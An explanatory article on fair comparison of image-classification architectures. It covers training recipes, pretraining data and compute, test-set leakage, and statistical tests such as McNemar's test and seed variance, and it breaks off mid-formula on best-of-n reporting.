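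Mehta and colleagues found a similar pattern in MobileNet, a series of small networks for phones. In previously reported scores, MobileNetV3-Large led MobileNetV1 by 4.3 points (75.2% versus 70.9%). When both were trained in CVNets, its lead shrank to one point (75.1% versus 74.1%), and MobileNetV1 overtook MobileNetV2, which scored 72.9%. The later designs are still much more efficient, since MobileNetV2 needs 301 million operations per image and MobileNetV3-Large 211 million, compared with 569 million for MobileNetV1.

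Older networks tend to gain most from retraining. In *FBNetV3*, Dai, Wan and colleagues (2020) used an automated search to find a training recipe for one recent network, FBNetV2-L3, then applied it unchanged to others. FBNetV2-L3 gained 0.8 points, ResNet-50 gained 3.1 (reaching 79.2%), ResNet-101 gained 3.8, and AlexNet, from 2012, gained 5.7. AlexNet probably gained more than FBNetV2-L3 because its published score was further below what the network could achieve, not because the recipe suited it better.

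### Why one recipe for all is not neutral

Training every candidate with the same recipe is the obvious remedy, but as noted earlier, the recipe may suit some designs better than others. Wightman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which is the same design as ViT-S. They put considerable effort into tuning a recipe for each, with 300 epochs and the same batch size in both cases. The recipe for ResNet-50 was A2, and they called the one for DeiT-S T2. They then trained both networks with both recipes:

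| Architecture | A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | T2, tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 scores 0.3 points higher than DeiT-S when both are trained with the A2 recipe, but 1.2 points lower when both are trained with T2. Two papers that each reported results for only one of these recipes could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both networks were trained identically in each comparison. The effect of the recipe depends on the network, since switching from A2 to T2 lowers ResNet-50's score by 0.7 points and raises DeiT-S's by 0.8.

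The A2 result is close enough that chance could matter. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, DeiT-S leads with both recipes, by 0.2 points with A2 and 1.3 with T2. Overall, the results slightly favour DeiT-S, but changing the recipe shifts the gap on the standard test by 1.5 points, more than the gap with either recipe.

The experiment is useful beyond these two networks because it suggests a stricter test. An architecture that wins even with its rival's recipe has a much stronger claim to be better. Neither network passes that test on the standard images. Dai and colleagues made a similar swap with two networks from their FBNetV3 family, and there one of them does pass:

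| Architecture | Recipe found for FBNetV3-B | Recipe found for FBNetV3-E |
|---|---|---|
| FBNetV3-B | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| FBNetV3-E | 80.8% | 81.3% |

Each network loses accuracy with the other's recipe, but FBNetV3-E is ahead in both columns, as expected given that it uses about 65% more operations. Its lead is 1.0 points with one recipe and 2.8 with the other, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Dai and colleagues noticed that smaller networks tended to need less regularization, which is consistent with the direction of the losses.

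Wightman and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger networks. ResNet-152 scored 81.8% with unmodified A2 and 82.4% after they strengthened RandAugment, Mixup and stochastic depth. EfficientNet-B4 scored only 81.6% with A1, compared with its published 82.9%. Treating 81.6% as the network's potential would underrate it by at least 1.3 points.

Changing a single training setting can change which architecture scores higher. Dai and colleagues compared two enlarged versions of ResNet-18, one with wider layers and one with twice the depth. After 30 epochs the two networks were effectively tied, with the wider one at 70.8% and the deeper one at 70.7%. After 90 epochs the deeper one led by 73.8% to 73.3%. The reversal was clearer when the researchers changed only the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The wider network was 0.25 points ahead with the stronger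 decay and 0.36 points behind with the weaker decay.

Some training techniques help one architecture and harm another. In *Bag of Tricks*, adding distillation to the other refinements raised ResNet-50-D's accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered Inception-V3's by 0.4 and MobileNet's by 0.8. The teacher was a larger ResNet, and He and colleagues suggest that it was a poor match for students from other families. Their earlier switch to larger batches and 16-bit arithmetic helped MobileNet more, raising its accuracy by 2.9 points compared with 0.3 for ResNet-50.

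The differences can be much larger in fine-tuning. In *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise abnormalities in pictures from a swallowed camera. They measured macro-AUC, a class-averaged score where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.783 with a learning rate of 0.001. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.764 with a rate of 0.0001, but only 0.590 with EfficientNet-B0's recipe. Yang and colleagues think the larger updates erased what ConvNeXt-Tiny had learned in pretraining.

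Under the shared recipe, ConvNeXt-Tiny would have appeared to be 0.19 behind, but the gap was 0.02 when each architecture had a suitable learning rate. The second recipe also ran for up to 30 epochs instead of 15, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. The images came from only 43 patients, and results varied a lot between seeds. Still, a drop of 0.17 is too large to ignore, and an engineer who saw only the 0.590 could easily blame the architecture.

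### Three standards of fairness

No training recipe is neutral, so a fair comparison has to start from what the reader wants to know. Each of the three common standards suits a different purpose.

Training every architecture with the same recipe shows which one works best in that setup, which is what a company needs to know if it has a fixed training pipeline and wants to swap the network inside it. The method also works well for testing a small design change, because a recipe that suits ResNet-50 probably suits ResNet-50-D about equally well. It is least reliable for comparing very different designs, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, or networks of very different sizes, because the result then partly measures how closely each one resembles the network the recipe was made for.

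Comparing architectures using the best known recipe for each shows how accurate the available versions are, which matters most to someone who plans to download trained weights or copy a published recipe. In the experiment with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, ResNet-50 reaches 79.9% and DeiT-S reaches 80.4%. But this method favors popular architectures, which benefit from years of other people's work. ResNet-50 has had far more attention than most of its competitors, and its best score was still rising eight years after its release.

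Trying the same number of recipe settings for each architecture shows what a team can expect for a given amount of effort. This is the fairest basis for choosing an architecture to train from scratch, and it avoids favoring a design because it is famous. The best choice can depend on how many settings the team tries. A network that works with almost any learning rate will do well after three settings, but a more sensitive one might overtake it after thirty. Papers rarely report enough about tuning for readers to apply this standard afterwards. Even Wightman and colleagues, who tuned both recipes carefully, describe the effort for each network only as significant.

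FBNetV3 takes the idea of matching recipes to architectures furthest, by searching for both together. The search covered about 10¹⁷ possible architectures and 10⁷ recipes, far too many to train, so Dai and colleagues built a small network that predicts accuracy from a description of an architecture and its recipe. They first trained it to predict simple properties, such as the number of operations, that take almost no compute to calculate. They then trained batches of promising candidates on 200 ImageNet classes and used the results to improve the predictions. Finally, an evolutionary search repeatedly altered the best combinations and kept those with the highest predicted scores. The whole process took about 10,700 GPU-hours.

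The search found strong combinations, but that alone doesn't show that the architectures are better. FBNetV3-E scored 81.3%, one point above EfficientNet-B2's published 80.3%, but only FBNetV3-E was trained with distillation from a teacher network. Without the teacher, it scored 80.4%, so nearly all of the accuracy gain came from distillation. FBNetV3-E's remaining advantage is that it needs 27% fewer operations for about the same accuracy.

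### Gains that come from the design

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that architecture hardly matters. The clearest counterexample is ConvNeXt. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu and colleagues started with ResNet-50 and first changed only the recipe, to one similar to those used for vision transformers. This raised its score from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then kept the recipe fixed and changed the design step by step, borrowing ideas from transformers and from other convolutional networks:

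| Stage | Top-1 | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 billion |
| ResNet-50, new recipe | 78.8% | 4.1 billion |
| Layers redistributed, new first layer | 79.5% | 4.4 billion |
| Filters that each process one feature map, wider layers | 80.5% | 5.3 billion |
| Rearranged blocks with 7-by-7 filters | 80.6% | 4.2 billion |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers, separate layers for shrinking the maps | 82.0% | 4.5 billion |

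The recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points and the design for 3.2. Comparing the finished network with ResNet-50's older score would have made the design's contribution look almost twice as large as it was. Still, 3.2 points is a large gain for about 10% more operations. The finished network, called ConvNeXt-T, also beat Swin-T, a transformer that uses the same number of operations and scored 81.3% with a similar recipe.

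The steps are more informative together than individually. Giving each filter a single feature map to process lowered accuracy to 78.3% and nearly halved the computation. The team then widened the layers, which raised accuracy to 80.5% and brought computation above its original level. Neither change makes much sense without the other, so dividing the gain between them would be arbitrary.

The 3.2-point gap also depends on how well the recipe suited ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues had already reached 79.8% with ResNet-50 using the A2 recipe, which also runs for 300 epochs. Using that result would reduce the architecture's share to 2.2 points. Using Ye and colleagues' 81.0% would reduce it to 1.0, but that probably understates the difference, because it compares a heavily tuned ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt-T trained on its first published recipe. ConvNeXt-T leads in every comparison, but its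 advantage is more realistically one to three points than the original six.

Smaller design changes can also help across training recipes. ResNet-50-D beats ResNet-50 by 0.3 to 0.6 points with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes. The lead is small but consistent, and *Bag of Tricks* also reports a gain of 0.95 points from the design changes.

The same approach can test whether a popular component is responsible for a good score. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, process an image's patches as a sequence and carry forward a compact summary of earlier patches, instead of comparing every pair as attention does. In *MambaOut* (2024), Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang removed the state-space part from Mamba's blocks, leaving essentially a convolution with a gate that controls how much of each value passes through. They trained the result with a recipe based on DeiT's. Their small version scored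 84.1%, compared with 83.7% for LocalVMamba-S, a state-space model that needs more computation. This makes it hard to argue that the state-space part gives these models their ImageNet accuracy. It doesn't prove that the simpler network is better, because the gap is only 0.4 points and the Mamba scores came from earlier papers, whose recipes were similar but not identical. On object detection and segmentation, where the images are larger and the sequences longer, the best state-space models remained ahead.

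## Allowing for pretraining data and computing budget

Most of the comparisons so far involved networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but nearly all the networks at the top of the leaderboards were first trained on far more images. Extra pretraining data can raise a network's score more than a change of architecture does. Some architectures also gain more from it than others, so changing the data can reverse the ranking of two architectures.

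### When transformers overtake convolutional networks

Pretraining on other images helps because much of what a network needs to recognise a fire engine, such as edges, textures and wheels, also appears in pictures of other things. With more images, the network also trains on each one fewer times, so it has less chance to memorise them.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer and pretrained it on three datasets. These were ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k (14 million images in about 21,000 classes, including those of ImageNet-1k) and JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 303 million images in about 18,000 classes. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet-1k with 384-pixel images:

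| Network | Weights | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.91% | 83.97% | 84.15% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.53% | 85.15% | 87.12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | | 85.13% | 88.04% |

With the smallest dataset, ViT-L/16 is 1.4 points worse than the smaller ViT-B/16. With the largest, it is 3 points better.

The comparison with convolutional networks also reversed. Large ResNets from a project called BiT beat the transformers when both were pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone. After pretraining on JFT-300M and fine-tuning at higher resolution, ViT-L/16 scored 87.76% and ViT-H/14 scored 88.55%, while the best BiT network scored 87.54%.

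To locate the crossover, the team pretrained networks on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, keeping the settings the same. They then froze the networks and fitted a simple classifier to a few labelled ImageNet images. ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, runs slightly faster than ResNet-50. It did much worse than ResNet-50 when pretrained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152.

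Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to convolution's built-in assumptions, which help most when data is scarce. A vision transformer has to learn even the layout of the image, because its position codes start with no information about which patches are neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar codes, as did patches in the same row or column.

The number of images at which the crossover occurs depends on the training recipe. DeiT-B, which has the same design as ViT-B/16 but a better recipe, scored 83.1% without extra data. That recovers 5.2 of the 6.1 points that ViT-B/16 had gained from ImageNet-21k. The claim that vision transformers need tens of millions of images therefore applies to the recipes of 2020. More data still helps with a strong recipe. OpenCodePapers lists a ViT-B at 86.7% with a later DeiT recipe and ImageNet-21k pretraining.

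### One network, three datasets

MaxViT-B is a good network for measuring the effect of pretraining data because the archived leaderboard has three rows for it at 512 pixels. It lists 86.7% with no dataset in the name, 88.38% with "21K" and 88.82% with "JFT". *MaxViT*, the original paper by Tu, Talebi and colleagues, reports the same scores, except that it gives the first as 86.66%, before rounding. ImageNet-21k adds 1.7 points to the ImageNet-1k score, and JFT-300M adds another 0.4.

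Other recent networks gain about as much from ImageNet-21k. These scores, which Tu and colleagues collected, are all for 384-pixel images:

| Network | Type | ImageNet-1k only | With ImageNet-21k | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 85.5% | 87.5% | 2.0 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 84.5% | 86.4% | 1.9 |
| CoAtNet-3 | mixed | 85.8% | 87.6% | 1.8 |
| MaxViT-B | mixed | 86.3% | 88.2% | 1.9 |

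*MViTv2* (2021) reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gained its large transformer 2.2 points. The original ViT-L/16 gained 8.6, but these later transformers have stronger training recipes and designs, and they benefit about as much as ConvNeXt. ImageNet-21k should therefore add roughly two points for a modern network of this size.

That is enough to reverse a ranking. MaxViT-B is ahead of ConvNeXt-L in both columns, but ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k beats MaxViT-B without it by 1.2 points. Someone who compared only those two results would wrongly conclude that ConvNeXt-L is the better design.

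The gains come from more training computation as well as more data. Tu and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained MaxViT for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k, 90 on ImageNet-21k and 14 on JFT, with weaker augmentation on the two larger datasets. Multiplying epochs by dataset size gives about 0.4 billion, 1.3 billion and 4.2 billion images processed. Each step up in data therefore also used about three times as much training computation. This overlap is hard to avoid, since keeping the computation fixed would mean fewer passes through the larger dataset.

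Data also affects which size of network is worth using. At 512 pixels, MaxViT-L has 212 million weights and MaxViT-B has about 120 million. MaxViT-L is more accurate by 0.04 points (20 images) with ImageNet-1k alone, by 0.08 with ImageNet-21k and by 0.59 with JFT. An engineer who can't use JFT weights would be running a much larger network for almost no gain in accuracy.

### When the dataset is private

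ImageNet-21k is public, but only Google can train on JFT. Outside researchers can't train a competing architecture on the same images, so they can't tell how much of a JFT score comes from the architecture. They also can't check the dataset for copies of test images. Unless the trained weights are downloadable, the ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k rows are a better guide to what the reader can achieve.

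The name "JFT" also covers several datasets. *CoAtNet* (2021) puts results from JFT-300M and the roughly ten times larger JFT-3B in one table. CoAtNet-5 scored 89.77% with JFT-300M and CoAtNet-7 scored 90.88% with JFT-3B, so the difference reflects both the network and the data.

Some leaderboard rows don't name the pretraining dataset. OpenCodePapers lists "CoAtNet-3 (21k)" at 87.6% and "CoAtNet-3 @384" at 88.52%. According to Tu and colleagues, both scores are for 384-pixel images and the higher one comes from JFT pretraining, although the row names suggest that it comes from image size. The rows for ViT-H/14 and NFNet-F4+ also omit JFT.

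### Convolutional networks with a large budget

The early results led many researchers to believe that transformers make better use of very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), using NFNet, a family of convolutional networks from 2021. They pretrained NFNets of different depths and widths on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes. They left the design unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, which ranged from a quarter to eight.

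The budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4, a Google chip for training neural networks. One core-hour is one core running for an hour. After each run, the team measured the loss on 130,000 images that they had kept out of training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the best results at each budget lay close to a straight line, which means that

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing budget and a and b are positive constants. Each doubling of the budget therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

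The best way to use a larger computing budget was to increase the network's size and the number of epochs at the same rate. With four times the computation, a team would roughly double both. A comparison at a fixed budget can therefore be unfair if one network is too large or too small for that budget.

Smith and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet-1k and compared them with published results for vision transformers, estimating how long each transformer would take to pretrain on TPU-v4:

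| Network | Pretraining data | TPU-v4 core-hours | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Fine-tuning on several augmented copies of each image raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The best NFNet without extra data scored 86.8%, so large-scale pretraining added about 3.6 points, although the two networks also differ in size. The four networks in the table are within 0.25 points of each other.

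This is good evidence that a convolutional network can match vision transformers at a similar budget, but weaker evidence that budget matters more than architecture in general. The team didn't retrain the transformers, which had been trained on a different version of JFT with different recipes. The budgets also depend on the chip. NFNets are optimised for TPU-v4, and the paper's estimate for NFNet-F7+ on the older TPU-v3 is 250 core-hours, almost certainly a misprint for 250,000. The reported TPU-v3 figure for ViT-g/14 is 210,000, so on that chip the transformer would need less compute.

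Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found a clear advantage for transformers in a more controlled comparison, with every network pretrained on JFT-300M. Vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five test datasets. On ImageNet, ViT-L/16 reached 87.12% with 1,567 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while a triple-width ResNet-200 needed 3,306 exaFLOPs to reach 87.22%.

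The two studies are compatible, because NFNet is a newer design than ResNet. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers had compared transformers with weak convolutional baselines, typically the original ResNet. They conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complex patterns and trains stably. Architecture can still matter a lot among models that meet this condition. ResNet-200 meets it but needed twice as much computation as the transformer.

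### Why the best architecture can depend on scale

Even if the loss of every architecture follows the same kind of formula, the constants can differ. Suppose two architectures have these losses, with C in thousands of core-hours:

architecture 1: 3.0 × C^(−0.10)

architecture 2: 3.6 × C^(−0.15)

At 10,000 core-hours, architecture 1 has the lower loss, 2.38 compared with 2.55. At 100,000, architecture 2 is ahead with 1.80 compared with 1.89. The curves cross where

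C = (3.6 / 3.0)^(1 / 0.05) ≈ 38

or about 38,000 core-hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small experiment can pick the wrong design for a large project, and how a leaderboard of huge models can pick the wrong one for a small project.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures for language models, including several kinds of transformer and a convolutional network. It found that the architectures scaled differently and that the best one could change with size. Because the tasks were in language, the study doesn't show where the ranking of image classifiers would change.

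Evidence from vision is less direct. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the same set of scaling laws holds across architectures and datasets, but the exponents depend on details such as the training algorithm and regularization. Two networks that follow the same formula may therefore change order as the budget grows.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared how closely image networks match activity in the visual areas of primate brains. ResNet and EfficientNet reached a good match with less computation than ConvNeXt and ViT, and larger training sets narrowed the gap. This resembles the crossover in accuracy, although a network that matches brain activity well isn't necessarily the best classifier. ConvNeXt is convolutional but behaved more like ViT, which also suggests that the labels "convolutional"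 and "transformer" are too broad to predict how a design will scale.

### Two families with the same teacher

A release from Meta lets readers compare transformers and convolutional networks that have much more in common than most models on a leaderboard. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights on images without labels. They then distilled this one teacher into smaller vision transformers and four sizes of ConvNeXt.

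The models' sizes still need checking. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, includes two student models from each family. The smaller two are close in size, with 86 million weights in ViT-B/16 and 89 million in ConvNeXt-Base. But ViT-L/16 has 307 million and ConvNeXt-Large has 198 million, so a win for the larger transformer could be due to its size.

Testing the base-sized pair can show which student learned more from this teacher, without the usual differences in pretraining data, but not which architecture would do better if a team pretrained both from scratch. The teacher may be easier for a transformer student to imitate, because it is also a transformer and summarises the image in an extra token that ConvNeXt doesn't have. But DeiT, a transformer, learned more from a convolutional teacher than from another transformer, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

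Siméoni and colleagues also compared the distilled ConvNeXts with the original ones, which were trained on labels from ImageNet-22k (the full ImageNet set). This comparison keeps the architecture fixed and changes the training. On ImageNet validation images with corrected labels, the original ConvNeXt-L scored higher at 256 pixels (89.6% to 88.9%), but the distilled version scored higher at 512 (89.4% to 88.1%). On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, the distilled version led by 4.3 points at 256 pixels and 17.5 points at 512.

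Another experiment from the DINOv3 team shows that the choice of images matters as well as their number. The team trained networks for the same number of updates on different selections of images, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs. The network trained on uncurated web images scored 84.8% on ImageNet. The one trained on the final mixture, which combined selected web images with public datasets, scored 87.2%. Two leaderboard rows can therefore list equally large pretraining sets and still have scores a couple of points apart because of what the sets contain.

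### Test images in the pretraining data

A dataset collected from the web may contain copies of test images. A network trained on a test image and its label or caption may have memorized the answer, which would raise its score without making it better at classifying new images.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 0.14% of the ImageNet validation images, or about 70 out of 50,000. Near-duplicates are copies that differ only by small shifts or crops. If a network got all 70 right only because of the copies, its score would rise by 0.14 percentage points. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of the validation images, about 1,335, but those are in the training data of every network trained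 on ImageNet-1k.

Near-duplicates are more common for ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%.

The team also measured the effect on accuracy with CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions and can classify by comparing an image with the names of the classes. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training set. Then they removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set was, and trained CLIP again from scratch:

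| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% |
| Those close to validation images | 0.4 million | 68.62% | 49.58% |
| Those close to sketches | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% |

Removing the training images closest to the validation set lowered the ordinary ImageNet score by only 0.04 points, while removing those closest to the sketches lowered the sketch score by 5.4 points. Leakage therefore seems to be a small problem for the standard ranking and a larger one for claims about unusual images. Even for unusual images, leakage explains only part of CLIP's success. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same validation accuracy, would score about 14% on the sketches.

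These results may not carry over exactly to other datasets or to much larger networks, which can memorise more. Dosovitskiy et al. and Smith et al. both removed near-duplicates of their test images from JFT before pretraining, but readers can't check how well this worked.

Training images that resemble the test set without copying it have a much larger effect. Adding ImageNet's training images enlarged the LAION set by only 0.6% but raised CLIP's validation accuracy from 62.12% to 68.66%. ImageNet-1k also supplied one in ten of DINOv3's pretraining batches. Over a million updates with 4,096 images each, that amounts to about 320 passes through ImageNet-1k, although without labels. A score from "web-scale pretraining" may therefore depend heavily on ImageNet itself.

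### What to hold fixed

A comparison of two architectures should use results with the same pretraining data and a stated computing budget. The dataset's exact version matters, as does any teacher model used for distillation. The budget should specify the hardware and whether tuning and failed runs are included. DINOv3's main pretraining run took 61,440 GPU-hours, but Siméoni and colleagues put the whole project at roughly 9 million GPU-hours.

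Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L come close to meeting this standard. With ImageNet-21k pretraining and 384-pixel images, they score 87.3% and 87.5%. They have almost the same number of weights and use almost the same number of operations per image. If their training budgets were also similar, the two designs probably perform about equally well in this setting.

If two models differ in pretraining data or computing budget, or a paper doesn't state these, the comparison is between each architecture combined with its data, training recipe and computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* calls such comparisons "system-level". They are enough for an engineer who only wants to download a finished network. An engineer who plans to pretrain should look for results at a scale similar to their own, or run a small comparison at two or three budgets to see whether the gap between the architectures grows or shrinks as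 the budget increases.

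## Telling a real difference from noise

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, the well-matched pair above, are 0.2 points apart on ImageNet, or about 100 images. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on the reader's question. An engineer downloading a finished model needs to know which of the two would make fewer mistakes on new images of the same kind, while a team training a network needs to know whether one architecture would still win if both were retrained with new seeds. The choice of test images adds noise to both comparisons, and the training runs and tuning add more to the second.

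### The sampling error of a score

The 50,000 validation images are a sample from all the photographs that the organisers could have collected in the same way. Suppose a model would classify a share p of all such photographs correctly. Each test image then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n, so the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p is

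standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 80% accuracy, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 points. About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of p:

| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 80% | 0.18 points | ±0.35 points |
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 91% | 0.13 points | ±0.25 points |
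| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 68% | 0.47 points | ±0.9 points |
| A small specialist set | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |

Leaderboard models are all tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison than separate test sets would. If two models with about 80% accuracy were tested on separate sets of 50,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.18² + 0.18²) = 0.25 points, and a gap smaller than about 0.5 points could easily be chance.

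### McNemar's test

Some photographs are hard for nearly every network. If the test set contains a lot of them, both models' scores fall and the gap between them barely changes. A paired test therefore compares the models only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The standard paired test for classifiers is McNemar's test, introduced in 1947.

Suppose model A alone is right on 2,600 images and model B alone is right on 2,400. A leads by 200 images, or 0.4 points. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 5,000 images would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 5,000 tosses has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. So

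z = (2,600 − 2,400) / √(2,600 + 2,400) = 2.83

Equally accurate models would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 200 comparisons. The usual threshold for significance is once in 20, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. The unpaired calculation would have given a z of 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, which is below that threshold.

Many papers use a squared version with a small correction for whole numbers:

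χ² = (|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

Here n₀₁ and n₁₀ are the two counts. The example gives 7.92, which is above the threshold of 3.841. *BACH* (2018), a report on a competition to classify breast-tissue images, applied this formula to the ten best entries. When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does when the two counts add up to less than 25.

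The same two accuracies can lead to different conclusions, depending on how many test cases only one of the models gets right. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) compares models with 99.7% and 99.6% accuracy on 10,000 test cases. Suppose the better model alone is right on 11 cases and the other alone on 1. If the models were equally accurate, an exact test gives a 0.6% probability of a split at least that uneven. If the counts are 25 and 15, the gap is still ten cases, but χ² is 2.0, well below the threshold for significance.

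Leaderboards rarely publish the answers for individual images, so a reader usually can't run the test without downloading both models. It is still possible to work out how large a gap would have to be:

smallest significant gap = 1.96 × √(d / n)

where d is the share of images on which exactly one model is right. On ImageNet the answer is 0.12 points if d is 2%, 0.20 points if it is 5% and 0.28 points if it is 10%. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L would therefore have to disagree in this way on no more than about 5% of the images for their gap to count. CoCa's ten-image lead over BASIC-L would be significant only if exactly one of them was right on 26 images or fewer. Each makes about 4,500 mistakes, so that is very unlikely.

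### Small test sets and apparent ties

A test can also fail to detect a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates a comparison on 500 test cases between two models whose true accuracies differ by 2 points. McNemar's test detected the difference only about 25% of the time. When it did, the measured gap was on average 1.9 times the true one, because the result was significant only when the sample happened to favour the better model. A significant lead on a small test set is therefore likely to shrink on a larger one.

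In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 126 classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. The median test set had 500 images, and the median improvement in accuracy was one percentage point, which is five images in a set that size. Only 13% of the papers tested for significance. In 86% of the 126 papers, the estimated probability that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%. The papers didn't report how often the competing models were right on the same images, so the researchers had to estimate this, but their conclusion held across a range of plausible values. Supporting a one-point improvement would typically take at least 4,000 test images.

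If a test finds no significant difference, the models may be equally good or the test set may be too small to separate them. An equivalence test can distinguish the two. The researcher first chooses a margin too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) reports this test for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on 4,000 images of the digestive tract. ResNet-50 scored 92.12% and ViT-B/16 scored 91.70%, with an interval for the gap of −0.33 to +1.18 points. The chosen margin was 3 points, so the two count as equivalent. They would not with a margin of 1 point, and most of the gaps people argue about on ImageNet are smaller than that.

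### One recipe, 100 seeds

Those tests take the finished models as given. To find out how much a score changes when a team trains the same network again, Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with their 300-epoch A2 recipe using 100 different seeds:

| Test set | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Seed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 79.72% | 0.10 | 79.50% | 79.98% | 79.85% |
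| ImageNet with corrected labels | 85.37% | 0.08 | 85.21% | 85.55% | 85.45% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.99% | 0.23 | 67.39% | 68.69% | 67.90% |

The team's reference weights come from seed 0, which is not among the 100 seeds. They score 0.13 points above average on the validation images and 0.09 below average on ImageNet-V2. No seed was best on both test sets, and one that stood out on ImageNet-V2 was only average on the validation images. The 80.4% for the A1 recipe also comes from seed 0, while the average over ten seeds was 80.24%.

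With a standard deviation of 0.10 points for each run, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10 = 0.14 points. Two runs of the same network will differ by less than about 0.28 points 95% of the time. ResNet-50's 0.3-point lead over DeiT-S with the A2 recipe is right at this limit.

Changing only the random seed can shift a network's ImageNet accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports results for three pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with 50 seeds. A ResNet-50 pretrained with labels scored between 75.25% and 75.69%, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels between 74.98% and 75.35%, and a vision transformer pretrained without labels between 76.63% and 77.09%. The two ResNet-50 ranges overlap, so comparing one run of each could have put them in the wrong order. The worst transformer run beat the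 best ResNet-50 run by almost a point, so no choice among these seeds would have changed that result. These figures may understate the variation, because every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights and only the last layer was new.

### The best of many runs

A team that trains a network 100 times and reports the highest score will look better than a team that trains it once. The size of the advantage is predictable. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that all n of them fall below a value x is

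P(best of n < x) = Φ(z)ⁿ

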